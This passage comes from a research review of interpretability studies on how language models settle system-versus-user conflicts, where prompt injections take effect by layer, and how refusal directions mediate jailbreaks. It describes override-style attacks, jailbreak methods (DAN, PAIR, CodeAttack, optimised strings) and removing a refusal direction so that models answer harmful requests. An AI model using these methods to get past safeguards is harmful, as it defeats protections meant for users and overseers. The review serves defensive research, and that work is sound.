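Balp-Straffon and colleagues next examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their best linear probe predicted whether it would follow the system or the user instruction with 97% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 50%.

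A high score is expected because a model about to write French must differ internally from one about to write English. The researchers therefore also trained a classifier on descriptions of the prompts, which gave the pair of rules, the wording of each rule, and which rule was in the system message. That classifier reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points.

This comparison probably makes the probe look better than it is. The classifier adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it cannot learn that swapping the rules matters differently for different pairs. If a model always prefers English to Spanish, for example, it follows the system instruction only when that instruction specifies English. The pair and the arrangement together predict the outcome perfectly, but a classifier that adds separate effects would do little better than guessing. Geng and colleagues found many such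 preferences. A fairer baseline would include every combination of pair and arrangement.

The probes also transferred poorly between types of conflict. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes reached 95% and 93% when the researchers pooled all the conflicts. Probes trained on one category, such as formatting, and tested on another averaged only 50% and 56%. Those two models may not have a single general signal for the system instruction overriding the user's.

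*Who is In Charge?* had studied the same Llama model with 120,000 prompts. Probes could decode the outcome of a conflict from about layer 10. The direction for system-versus-user conflicts differed from the directions for social conflicts, in which one user message quotes conflicting instructions from, say, a chief executive and an intern.

The same study estimated how much each instruction contributed, through the attention heads, to the first word of the reply. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When the conflict was between a majority and a minority opinion, the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of prompts. An attacker who claims social authority may therefore have more influence over this model than one who imitates its system message.

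### Why the best probe steered badly

To test for a causal effect, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts: JSON (a data format) or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and two different opening words. They trained a probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions, and added the average to the activations while the model generated text. The rate at which the model followed the system instruction rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

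These figures count only replies that a filter classified as genuine. In one setting with a different direction, 98% of the replies were repetitive loops, yet the automatic check scored 28% as obeying the system instruction. The tense check also wrongly accepted future tense as present.

The direction that best separated the two outcomes at layer 12 raised obedience only to 15.6%, and it caused refusals and repetition. The researchers had calculated it as

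θ = Σ⁻¹(μₛ − μᵤ),

where μₛ and μᵤ are the average activations when the system and the user win, and Σ describes how activations vary within each outcome. The formula gives most weight to features that differ consistently, even if they differ only slightly.

An invented example with two features shows how this can go wrong. The first feature differs by 4 between the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 4. The second differs by 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.2, so it separates the outcomes much better. The formula gives (4/16, 0.5/0.04) = (0.25, 12.5), which points almost entirely along the second feature. A step of length 4 in this direction changes the first feature by 0.08 and the second by 20 standard deviations. If later layers use the first feature to choose between the outcomes, the step barely affects the choice but pushes the second feature far outside its normal range, which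 could explain the repetition.

The average of the four probes also did better than any single probe. At a somewhat lower strength, the single probes gave 11% to 26% obedience and the average gave 39.5%. Perhaps each probe contains a shared "system wins" part and a part specific to its own conflict, and averaging cancels some of the specific parts.

Alternatively, the four directions may have no shared part, and the average may combine directions that each work on one conflict. A probe that raised obedience to 65% on its own conflict and left the other three at 13% would score 26% overall, the top of the observed range. Averaging the directions from three conflicts and testing the result on the fourth would help decide between these explanations.

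The evidence that steering made the model prioritise the system's instructions over the user's comes mainly from two conflicts, lists and opening words. In both, obedience to the system rose above 65% in both arrangements. Those arrangements require opposite outputs, so steering must have favoured the system's side. For JSON, obedience reached 85% when the system asked for plain text but stayed at its floor when the system asked for JSON. A simple push towards plain text would produce the same result. Steering on tense also worked in only one arrangement.

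Random directions matter as a control here because a random vector sometimes shortened replies in *Who is In Charge?*, which also steered this model at layer 12. The paper's main vector, meant to carry obedience over from social conflicts to system messages, shortened replies whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. The paper describes this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role, but a vector that merely shortened replies would produce the same result. In the four-conflict experiment, the failure of the most separable direction is a partial control, but a set of random directions of equal length would be a better one.

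### How a model stores an instruction

A model has to represent two instructions before it can choose between them. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters represent instructions, using pairs of tasks with the same question but different instructions. For example, the model was given the name of an animal and had to state either the animal's typical colour or whether it can fly.

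They saved the activations at the last token of the instruction and inserted them into a run that contained only a filler token and the animal's name. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. So the model has formed a usable summary of what to do by the end of the instruction, before it reads the question. The researchers call this summary an instruction vector.

Patching activations into two layers together helped more than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose patching layer 3 alone raises a score by 2, patching layer 7 alone raises it by 3, and patching both raises it by 12. A researcher who patched only one layer at a time would conclude that both layers are unimportant.

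A linear probe could identify the task from these activations with over 98% accuracy, even in base models, before any instruction training. In the 1-billion-parameter models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention links from the instruction to the answer. Different instructions activated similar heads in the early layers and different ones later, so the researchers describe instruction vectors as "circuit selectors". Because the tracing involved no intervention, it shows that the active heads vary with the instruction but doesn't establish that the vector selects them.

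Heo and colleagues had earlier looked for a single dimension of a model's activations that produces instruction-following. Steering studies suggest that one dimension may not be enough. *SAIF* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, and had to combine several of these features with carefully chosen weights. Even then, the model sometimes followed only part of a complex instruction.

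None of these experiments gave the model two conflicting instructions. A researcher could extend the patching method to conflicts by replacing the system instruction's vector with one from a rule that agrees with the user's instruction. If the model then followed the user more often, the original vector would be part of how the model chooses between the two instructions.

### The same heads before and after tuning

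Instruction tuning might build new components for settling conflicts or adjust existing ones. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their tuned versions. It studied conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. For example, a prompt might state that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then ask the model to complete a sentence about his sport.

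The researchers ranked the attention heads by how strongly a small change in each head's output would move the model between the two answers. The base and tuned versions of each model shared eight or nine of their top ten heads. The connections between components overlapped less, especially in Qwen.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of five heads that favoured the prompt's answer with each head's average output. The share of replies that followed the prompt fell from 87% to about 4% in the base version of Gemma, and from 37% to about 3% in the tuned version. Doing the same to five random heads from the later layers changed the share by about zero on average. In all six models, the chosen heads had a larger effect than any of ten random sets.

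Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights these heads rather than replacing them. This made the models more sceptical, but only of short claims. Tuned models accepted a one-sentence falsehood 22% to 37% of the time, compared with 65% to 87% for base models. When a fluent passage presented the same falsehood with supporting details, the tuned models accepted it 88% to 99% of the time.

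The result may not apply to conflicts between system and user messages. These prompts had no role tags, and both versions of a model already had to weigh prompts against memory. A model has to learn from tuning to give one role priority over another. It might use the same heads to do this, but a test without roles can't show that.

### Attention to the system prompt

Training on the hierarchy could work by making a model attend more to the system message. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, checked this after training models by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good replies. Their method rewards usefulness to the user but requires a minimum level of obedience to the system. For each reply, the training signal is

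A = A_user + λA_system,

where the two terms measure how much better the reply is than others to the same prompt, from the user's and the system's point of view. The weight λ grows when the average system score is below 0.7 and shrinks when it is above.

In Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the system score on conflicting prompts from 0.56 to 0.70 and the user score from 0.26 to 0.47. Attention changed much less. On 200 test prompts, the share of attention from the last prompt token to the system message rose from 82.2% to 82.7%, and the share to the user message fell from 9.9% to 9.5%.

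Chen and colleagues call this a systematic shift but note that attention weights do not prove cause. A shift of half a percentage point seems too small to explain the change in behaviour, although an average over many heads could hide a large change in a few. The starting level is also hard to interpret. About 64% of the attention went to the first fifth of the prompt, but much of that may have gone to a first-token sink rather than the operator's rules.

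Another of their comparisons suggests that attention matters even less. A method that directly increases attention to the system message while the model runs scored 0.57 on the conflicting prompts, almost the same as the unmodified model.

Editing the information that attention heads copy had a far larger effect in other models. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each instruction contributed through each head to the first word of the reply. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system's, they enlarged the vectors taken from the system's words and shrank those taken from the user's. On the benchmark that Geng and colleagues built, obedience to the system instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.2% to 83.2% in Llama-3.1-70B.

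But someone first has to mark which words belong to which instruction. The edit can also weaken any instruction the researchers select. When both instructions were in the user message, the edit cut how often Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the source with more organisational authority from 42.1% to 14.9%. The method therefore shows that these vectors carry an instruction's influence, but not how the unedited model determines whose instruction should have more.

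### Has anyone found a circuit?

In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of components and connections that together perform a particular computation. To call something a circuit, researchers should show that removing its components disrupts the behaviour being studied more than removing similar components does, and that information passes between the circuit's components as claimed.

An attention head can react to a conflict between instructions without affecting which one the model follows. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) ranks heads by how much their attention changes between conflicting and compatible instructions, then selects the top few percent. This method would select heads even if none of them affected which instruction the model follows. To test whether selected heads have a causal effect, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends choosing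 them on one set of data and comparing them with matched controls on another. In its own example, five heads passed this test, but their effects were not reliably specific to the task. It also warns against trying to remove one head by zeroing part of the attention layer's final output, which doesn't work because the layer has already mixed the heads together.

By these standards, it is too early to speak of a circuit for conflicts between system and user instructions. Pandere and colleagues come closest to identifying a circuit, because they ablated specific heads and included random controls, but their evidence about the connections is weaker and the conflict they studied did not involve roles. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a direction that can influence the outcome of system-user conflicts in one model, but they did not identify the components that produce or use it. Zeng and colleagues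 select heads separately for each prompt, so their method does not identify a fixed set.

Researchers have studied Llama-3.1-8B most closely here, but it is a poor choice for finding a mechanism that enforces the hierarchy, because it obeys the system role less than its control condition predicts. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b would be better choices. A researcher could use half of the 41 conflicts to find heads whose removal eliminates the system advantage, then remove the same heads on the other half. They would be good candidates for part of a circuit if the advantage disappeared there too, the model still followed single instructions, and removing random heads had no such effect.

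## Locating the layers where an injected command takes effect

Researchers can look for the depth at which a model's internal state begins to determine whether an attack works, even without a known circuit. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, patched one layer at a time in five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also compared plain and disguised attacks inside the same model, which provides direct evidence about whether different kinds of attack share a mechanism.

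### Overwriting the last token, layer by layer

The system prompt made each model a customer-service assistant for a company called AcmeCorp and told it to decline questions about anything else. The 300 test queries included harmless questions, direct attacks such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, and disguised attacks that wrapped the order in a role-play or split it over several sentences. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the model dropped its role and did what the attack asked, and as resistant if it refused. Qwen3-4B, the main model, complied with 28% of the attacks.

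The patching had four steps:

1. Run the model on attacks it resists, record the activation of the last prompt token at one layer, and average these activations.
2. Run the model on an attack it obeys, and replace the last token's activation at that layer with the average.
3. Let the model write its reply and check whether it now resists.
4. Repeat this for every obeyed attack and at every layer tested.

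The flip rate is the share of attacks that change from obeyed to resisted. The table gives it for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced only what the layer's attention or its MLP added.

| Layer | Whole activation | Attention output only | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
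| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. But patching had little effect until layer 19 and had its largest effect at layer 24. The peak came at layer 28 of 40 in Qwen3-14B and layer 20 of 32 in Phi-3-mini. Across the five models, the peak fell between 63% and 91% of the way through the network.

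To rule out differences in text between the obeyed and resisted attacks as an explanation, Wen and colleagues took prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, depending on the random choice of words. They then patched layer 24 with several replacements.

| Replacement at layer 24 | Share of replies that resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Average of resisted attacks | 93% |
| A resisted run with matching content | 87% |
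| Average of obeyed attacks | 54% |
| A random change of the same size | 15% |

A state taken from a refusal produces refusals even when the prompt stays the same. The average state from obeyed attacks, however, hardly made the model more likely to obey. The experiment therefore shows how to stop an attack at layer 24 but not how to make one succeed there. The random change may have scored so low because it garbled the replies, and garbled replies don't count as refusals.

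### Why early patches fail

Patching the last token is a poor way to find early effects. If a researcher overwrites the last token's activation at layer 8 while the assistant processes the trail page, the hotel line's own tokens still carry the command, so heads in layer 9 and above can read it and write it back into the last token. The patch would then fail to block the command even if the early layers did most of the interpreting.

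Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, compared the effects of patching activations at the instruction word and at the last token. They gave Llama models short tasks, such as reading a record with two fields and returning the value of one of them, and copied in activations from a prompt that asked for the other field. Patching the word that named the field usually changed the answer in the early layers and rarely did so after a certain depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the last token changed almost nothing before that depth and changed some answers after it. A study limited to the last token would have missed the early effect.

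The late rise in Qwen3-4B therefore probably marks the depth at which the attack's influence has reached the last token and later layers no longer rebuild it from the text. A researcher could test this by repeating the sweep on the attack's own tokens, replacing their activations with those from a harmless sentence of the same length. If these patches stopped working at about layer 19, where the last-token patches start working, the command's influence would be moving from the attack's tokens to the last token around that layer.

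### A point of leverage

Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as an effective place to intervene, not as the place where the model first computes whether to comply. Their reason is that replacing the whole activation there flipped 90.5% of the attacks, while replacing only the attention output or only the MLP output flipped 21.4%. Most of the signal must therefore already have been in the residual stream when it entered the layer.

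Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an activation copied from a late layer contains the results of every layer before it. Suppose layers 19 to 23 each add 2 units towards compliance and layer 24 adds 1. Overwriting the activation after layer 24 removes all 11 units, although layer 24 added only 1 of them.

Other methods can point to other layers for the same reason. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights instead of activations and found that refusals of harmful requests depended mostly on MLPs, with layers 8 to 11 repeatedly the most important. The experiment was designed to find where a model stores what it needs to refuse, while Wen and colleagues looked for where a single edit can change the outcome, which can be in a much later layer.

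A late patch may also do little more than change the first word of the reply. The model uses the last layer's output only to choose the next word, and no later token attends to it. Yet patching that layer, layer 36, flipped 88.1% of the attacks, so a different first word was apparently enough to redirect most of the replies in this test. Some human attackers exploit this by telling a model how to begin its answer.

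A model's activations just before a word can predict that word well while revealing little about the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on Qwen3.5-4B as it reasoned through puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate 97% of the time but the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The pattern doesn't hold in every case, since the eventual answer was easier to read from Qwen3-8B on a different task. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a late activation contains a decision about the whole reply.

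One result suggests that layer 24 carries more than the first word of the reply. When the attack came after a harmless first exchange, patching layer 24 flipped 87.1% of the obeyed attacks, while patching layer 36 flipped only 48.4%. A direct control would start the reply with the first word of a refusal and leave the activations unchanged. If that stopped as many attacks as patching layer 24, the patch would add nothing beyond that word.

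### How many dimensions the patch needs

An activation in Qwen3-4B is a list of 2,560 numbers, and most of them turned out not to matter for the patch. Wen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. If h is the activation during an obeyed attack and μ is the average for resisted attacks, the reduced patch is

h′ = h + Pₖ(μ − h),

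where Pₖ keeps only the part of the change that lies along the first k directions. One direction flipped 33.3% of the attacks, four flipped 63.1% and eight flipped 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for the full patch. Eight directions also recovered about nine-tenths of the full effect in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

In a related test, a change along the best eight directions flipped 85.7% of the attacks, and a change of the same size along eight random directions flipped 38.1%. So the choice of directions matters, but a fair number of attacks fail after almost any large change. Mogford had the same problem when trying to patch role representations.

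We should also expect a few directions to be enough, since every patch pushes the activation towards the same average point. The model may use many more dimensions to compute whether to comply.

### Disguised attacks and the same late patch

Disguised attacks produced very different activations in Qwen3-4B from direct attacks. At every layer, the distance between these two groups was larger than the distance between direct attacks the model obeyed and those it resisted, and at layer 1 it was eight to nine times as large. A linear probe separated disguised attacks from direct ones perfectly at every layer.

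Wen and colleagues then patched the disguised attacks at layer 30 with the average from resisted direct attacks. This average included no disguised attacks.

| Replacement at layer 30 | Disguised attacks flipped |
|---|---|
| Average of resisted direct attacks | 96.5% |
| Average of harmless questions | 42.1% |
| Average of obeyed disguised attacks | 0% |
| Random noise of the same size | 0% |

They conclude that the two kinds of attack take separate paths through the early layers and meet at a shared late stage. The claim about separate paths is the weaker one. Role-plays and orders to ignore instructions differ in length, vocabulary and subject, so a model would represent them differently even if it obeyed both for the same reason. A few hundred texts are also easy to separate perfectly in 2,560 dimensions.

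The two clusters also stay apart in the late layers, so only the patch provides evidence for a shared stage. Harmless questions are the most informative control, because they produce a normal activation. Patching in their average activation stopped 42.1% of the attacks, 54 percentage points fewer than the replacement from resisted attacks, so that much of the effect depends on the replacement coming from resisted attacks.

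That gap has two possible explanations. Both kinds of attack may push the same late feature towards compliance, and the patch pushes it back. Or the patched state may make the model begin a refusal, which would end almost any reply regardless of how the attack worked. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that the average of obeyed attacks hardly increased obedience.

Patching the same state into harmless questions would help to separate these explanations. If the assistant then refused to explain how to return an AcmeCorp product, the state would be a general switch for refusing. A positive test of the shared feature would be to compute the difference in the model's state between direct attacks it obeys and direct attacks it resists, then add that difference to its state on disguised attacks it resists. If the feature is shared, the model should then carry out the command in each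 disguised attack. Researchers face a similar choice between explanations when several families of jailbreak respond to one refusal direction.

Experiments on agents suggest that the source of an injection may matter more than its wording. Yu and colleagues built steering directions for Qwen-2.5-7B from successful and failed attacks. When all the attacks came from the same simulated workplace chat, a direction built from three attack families kept 70% to 75% of its effect on the fourth. But directions transferred poorly between sources. One built from tool results cut the success of similar attacks from 85.2% to 15.4% but had almost no effect on attacks that arrived through the chat or the agent's stored memory. If all injections passed through a single late stage, these directions should have transferred better.

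### Where the patch loses its effect

The high flip rates come mostly from attacks written for the AcmeCorp test. The next table gives the results for other inputs and models, with a random change at the same layer for comparison.

| Setting | Layer | Resistant average | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two varied public collections | 24 | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| BIPIA | 24 | 69.6% | 13.0% |
| Gandalf | 24 | 65.9% | 31.8% |
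| Indirect injections | 36 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model | 21 | 6% | 4% |

In the two varied collections, patching layer 24 flipped 11 of 90 attacks (12.2%). Every layer tested from 26 to 36 flipped nine, so the peak is only two attacks higher. The contrast with the first 18 layers is somewhat firmer, since no patch there flipped more than three. One of the collections comes from the company deepset, which added translations and prompts that combine a harmless request with an injection. A single average probably works poorly for such a mixture. Building the average from the collections themselves didn't help, since the AcmeCorp average flipped more of the attacks (18.9%).

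The higher rates on BIPIA and Gandalf have weaknesses too. The BIPIA result comes from only 23 attacks that the model obeyed, and the researchers moved these from documents into the user's message, so they no longer tested indirect injection. Lakera's *Gandalf* collection contains about 1,000 very similar human-written orders to ignore instructions. On these, the random change was almost as effective as the real patch by layer 28 (61.4% against 63.6%). On both collections, the random change and the real patch were equally effective at layer 36, so we can learn little about attacks from high flip rates in the last layers.

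To test indirect injection, Wen and colleagues hid commands in 600 simulated search results on 300 topics. Qwen3-4B obeyed 150 of the commands. The average from the resisted commands did no better than the random change, and even the average from the obeyed commands stopped 43.3% of the attacks at layer 36. They think averaging over 300 topics obscured the difference between obeying and resisting.

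A separate pilot with 44 obeyed indirect attacks used the average from resisted direct attacks instead. At layer 24, this average flipped 95.5% of the attacks, while the pilot's own average flipped 15.9%. This supports the proposed explanation, although an average from harmless questions would be a stricter comparison, since it stopped many disguised attacks.

The patched replies in the pilot were coherent refusals. A refusal counts as success for an assistant meant to decline off-topic questions, but an assistant reading the trail page should still give the user the summary, without the Alder. A patch that made it refuse the whole task would stop the attack without restoring that behaviour.

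When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before replying, the best patch, at layer 31, flipped only 21% of the attacks. The reasoning may gradually determine whether the model follows the injected command, so one token at the end of the prompt no longer has much effect.

The near-zero result for Qwen3-30B-A3B is harder to interpret. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token through a few of its many MLPs, which might spread the computation over many routes. But gpt-oss-20b also has this design, and COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) found that steering along one direction strongly controlled whether it refused harmful requests, most effectively in layers 12 to 17 of 24. The design alone therefore does not prevent control from one layer, at least over refusals.

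### Agents spread the outcome over many tokens

Wen and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B as an agent. It followed 36 of 62 injections in one set of tasks and 10 of 24 in another. A probe detected injected tool results perfectly from the first layer. But patching with the resistant average worked no better than a random change at any layer, whether they patched the end of the prompt or the token where the agent began the attacker's action. At layer 16, patching that token flipped 28% of the first set, while a random change flipped 31%.

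Yu and colleagues had more success because they compared agent runs that shared a task and a tool result but differed in outcome. At layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, copying the last token's state from a hijacked run into resisted runs raised the attack success rate to 65.4%. A random direction gave 5.6%. Copying from resisted runs into hijacked ones lowered the success rate of the hijacked runs to 15.2%. These swaps can both start and stop an attack, which Wen and colleagues' averages did not do. The failure in Mistral-7B may therefore come partly from using one average for many different tasks.

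A single edit can still fail in longer runs. Yu and colleagues steered the model at one token, using a direction built from runs where the agent was hijacked and runs where it resisted, and grouped the results by how many steps the agent had taken.

| Agent's progress | Attack success, edit at layer 20 | Attack success, edit at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Second step | 33.3% | 41.7% |
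| Third step or later | 38.6% | 84.1% |

Without any edit, the attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time overall, so by the third step the edit at layer 24 probably had almost no effect. Editing every token of the tool result at that layer lowered the overall success rate to 32.3%, compared with 54.2% for the single-token edit, so other tokens in the tool result were evidently carrying the command forward.

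### Detecting an attack and acting on it

The gap between layer 1 and layer 24 looks large partly because the probe and the patch measure different things. The probe detects whether an attack is present, while the patch changes whether the model obeys it. A model could encode the presence of an attack at layer 1 and need twenty more layers to compare the attack with the system prompt. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that probes can also detect whether a model is carrying out the original task or the injected one, which is the better property to compare with patching results.

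Yu and colleagues' data allow this comparison for Qwen-2.5-7B. Their role direction could not separate hijacked runs from resisted ones at layers 4 and 8, but it could at layer 12, with an AUROC of 0.817. In their separate tool-choice test, copying the role coordinate changed no choices up to layer 16 but changed 82% of them at layer 18. The gap between the separation at layer 12 and the changed choices at layer 18 is about six of the model's 28 layers, though the two results come from different tasks.

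The gap is not limited to attacks. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of the person it is talking to in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. A probe was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, but patching at that layer had only 1% of its full effect on the model's final layer. Patching at layer 36 had 86%. Here too, they patched only the position just before the reply, so later layers could have rebuilt the information from the conversation.

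Wen and colleagues offer a further argument for the importance of layer 24. They reasoned that if the injected command takes effect there, that layer should also be the best place to detect attacks. They tested detectors on attacks and on harmless questions that use the vocabulary of attacks. The AUROC was 0.993 at layer 24, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. When they replaced letters in the attacks with similar-looking digits, the layer 1 detector caught only 13.3% of the attacks, while the other two caught them all.

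The match is suggestive, but a layer that represents meaning instead of spelling would also do well on this test, whether or not it affects obedience. The best layer for detection also varies widely between models. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect injected tool results in eight agent models. The best layer was the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, the 18th of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and about halfway through GLM-5.2. At those layers, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.93 on new attacks in new settings.

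Models seem to learn to recognise injections before any training to resist them. In a version of Qwen3-4B without instruction tuning, attacks were perfectly separable from ordinary questions at layer 1, yet the model obeyed 65% of them, compared with 28% for the tuned version. Dong and colleagues found strong signals of injection in two other untuned models. They also had a language model rewrite injections until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B, and the probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.999.

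To make the models act on this signal, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe flagged one. On difficult tasks, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage at every turn cut it to 3.6%, but also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 65.6% to 54.3%. With the probe, that share was 69.1%, so the probe mainly helped by keeping the passage out of harmless tasks.

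The warning might also protect a model that had not detected the injected command, by telling it to look for one. To test whether the early signal contributes, a researcher could remove the probe's direction from the activations and insert the same warning. If the attacks began to succeed again, and removing random directions had no such effect, the model would have been using that signal to resist them.

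## Jailbreak families and the refusal direction

The late patch that stopped both plain and disguised attacks worked by making the model refuse, which is the behaviour a jailbreak has to defeat. Since 2024, researchers have been able to turn refusal off and on in open models by editing a single direction, so they can test whether jailbreaks with very different wording all act on that direction in the same way.

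### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat format puts between the instruction and the reply. At each layer ℓ and each of these positions i, they subtracted one average from the other:

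r(i, ℓ) = μ_harmful(i, ℓ) − μ_harmless(i, ℓ).

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors. The researchers tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the vector that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

They removed the direction from every token at every layer. If r̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, each activation x becomes

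x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂.

Repeating this at every layer stops later layers from writing the direction back in. To add the direction, they set x′ = x + r at every token, but only at the layer the direction came from.

Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests that they had almost always refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

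General damage to the models is unlikely to explain why removing the refusal direction works. When the researchers removed the direction permanently by editing the models' weights, scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. Accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and includes some questions close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

### Judging harm and refusing

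Arditi and colleagues warned that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They could not tell these apart from their data, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not.

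*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found a harmfulness direction in activations at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction in activations at the format tokens after it. To tell their effects apart, the researchers asked models whether an instruction was harmful, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. A vector that makes the model represent the instruction as harmful should push it towards "Certainly", while a vector that only triggers refusal should push it towards "No".

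Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgment of harm. The second result is hard to interpret because the prompt requested one of two words, and one of them, "No", is also how many refusals begin. One of the researchers said that without this request the results could be mixed, with the model declining to answer in some cases and still replying with something like "No" in others.

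The distinction between harm and refusal may resolve an earlier disagreement. Arditi and colleagues added a machine-optimised string to harmful requests given to Qwen 1.8B. The string almost erased the refusal direction at the last token, while random strings of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. But Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. If harm and refusal are separate, the model could still represent the request as harmful while the heads fail to turn that into a refusal. However, the analysis of the heads covers only one string and one model.

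*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals during three kinds of successful jailbreak. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for the two signals were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 but nearly at right angles by layer 27. The table gives the measurements taken at layer 27, before the model wrote anything.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
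| DAN, a persona without rules | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR, rewriting by another language model | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, a request hidden in a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR attacks succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account. The signal may not determine the outcome at this layer, or it may partly reflect that the topic is sensitive. Chua and colleagues did not steer the signals during these attacks, so their measurements cannot show which explanation is right.

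They also found that signs of harm returned once the model began to reply. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became about as strong as in ordinary harmful replies. But they measured each group at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token.

They then trained models to activate the two signals together, which cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level in both of their main models. The training also taught the models to explicitly refuse harmful requests, so linking the signals may explain only part of the drop.

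### Several directions for refusal

Arditi and colleagues searched for one direction that works, which leaves open whether there are others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step to meet three goals. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

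They extended the search to cones, sets of directions that all control refusal. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions they sampled worked badly as the number of dimensions grew.

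Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for pairs in which removing either direction left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, and each could prevent some refusals. Removing more of them together prevented more refusals, and removing four worked better than removing the original difference-of-means direction.

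Removing one of several independent signals can be enough to stop a refusal. Suppose a model refuses when its signals add up to more than 6, and two of them contribute 4 and 3. Together they produce a refusal, but neither does so alone, so an attacker needs to suppress only one of them. Two jailbreaks could therefore succeed by suppressing different signals.

This search can find directions that the model rarely uses, and all of them were trained towards the same example replies. To test whether text could affect one of the independent directions, the researchers optimised strings to suppress it, and these strings overcame 36% of refusals. Human-written jailbreaks might also suppress it, but the experiment did not include any.

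Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, these directions were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any one of them at full strength made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts that deserved refusal and at least 93% of those that did not.

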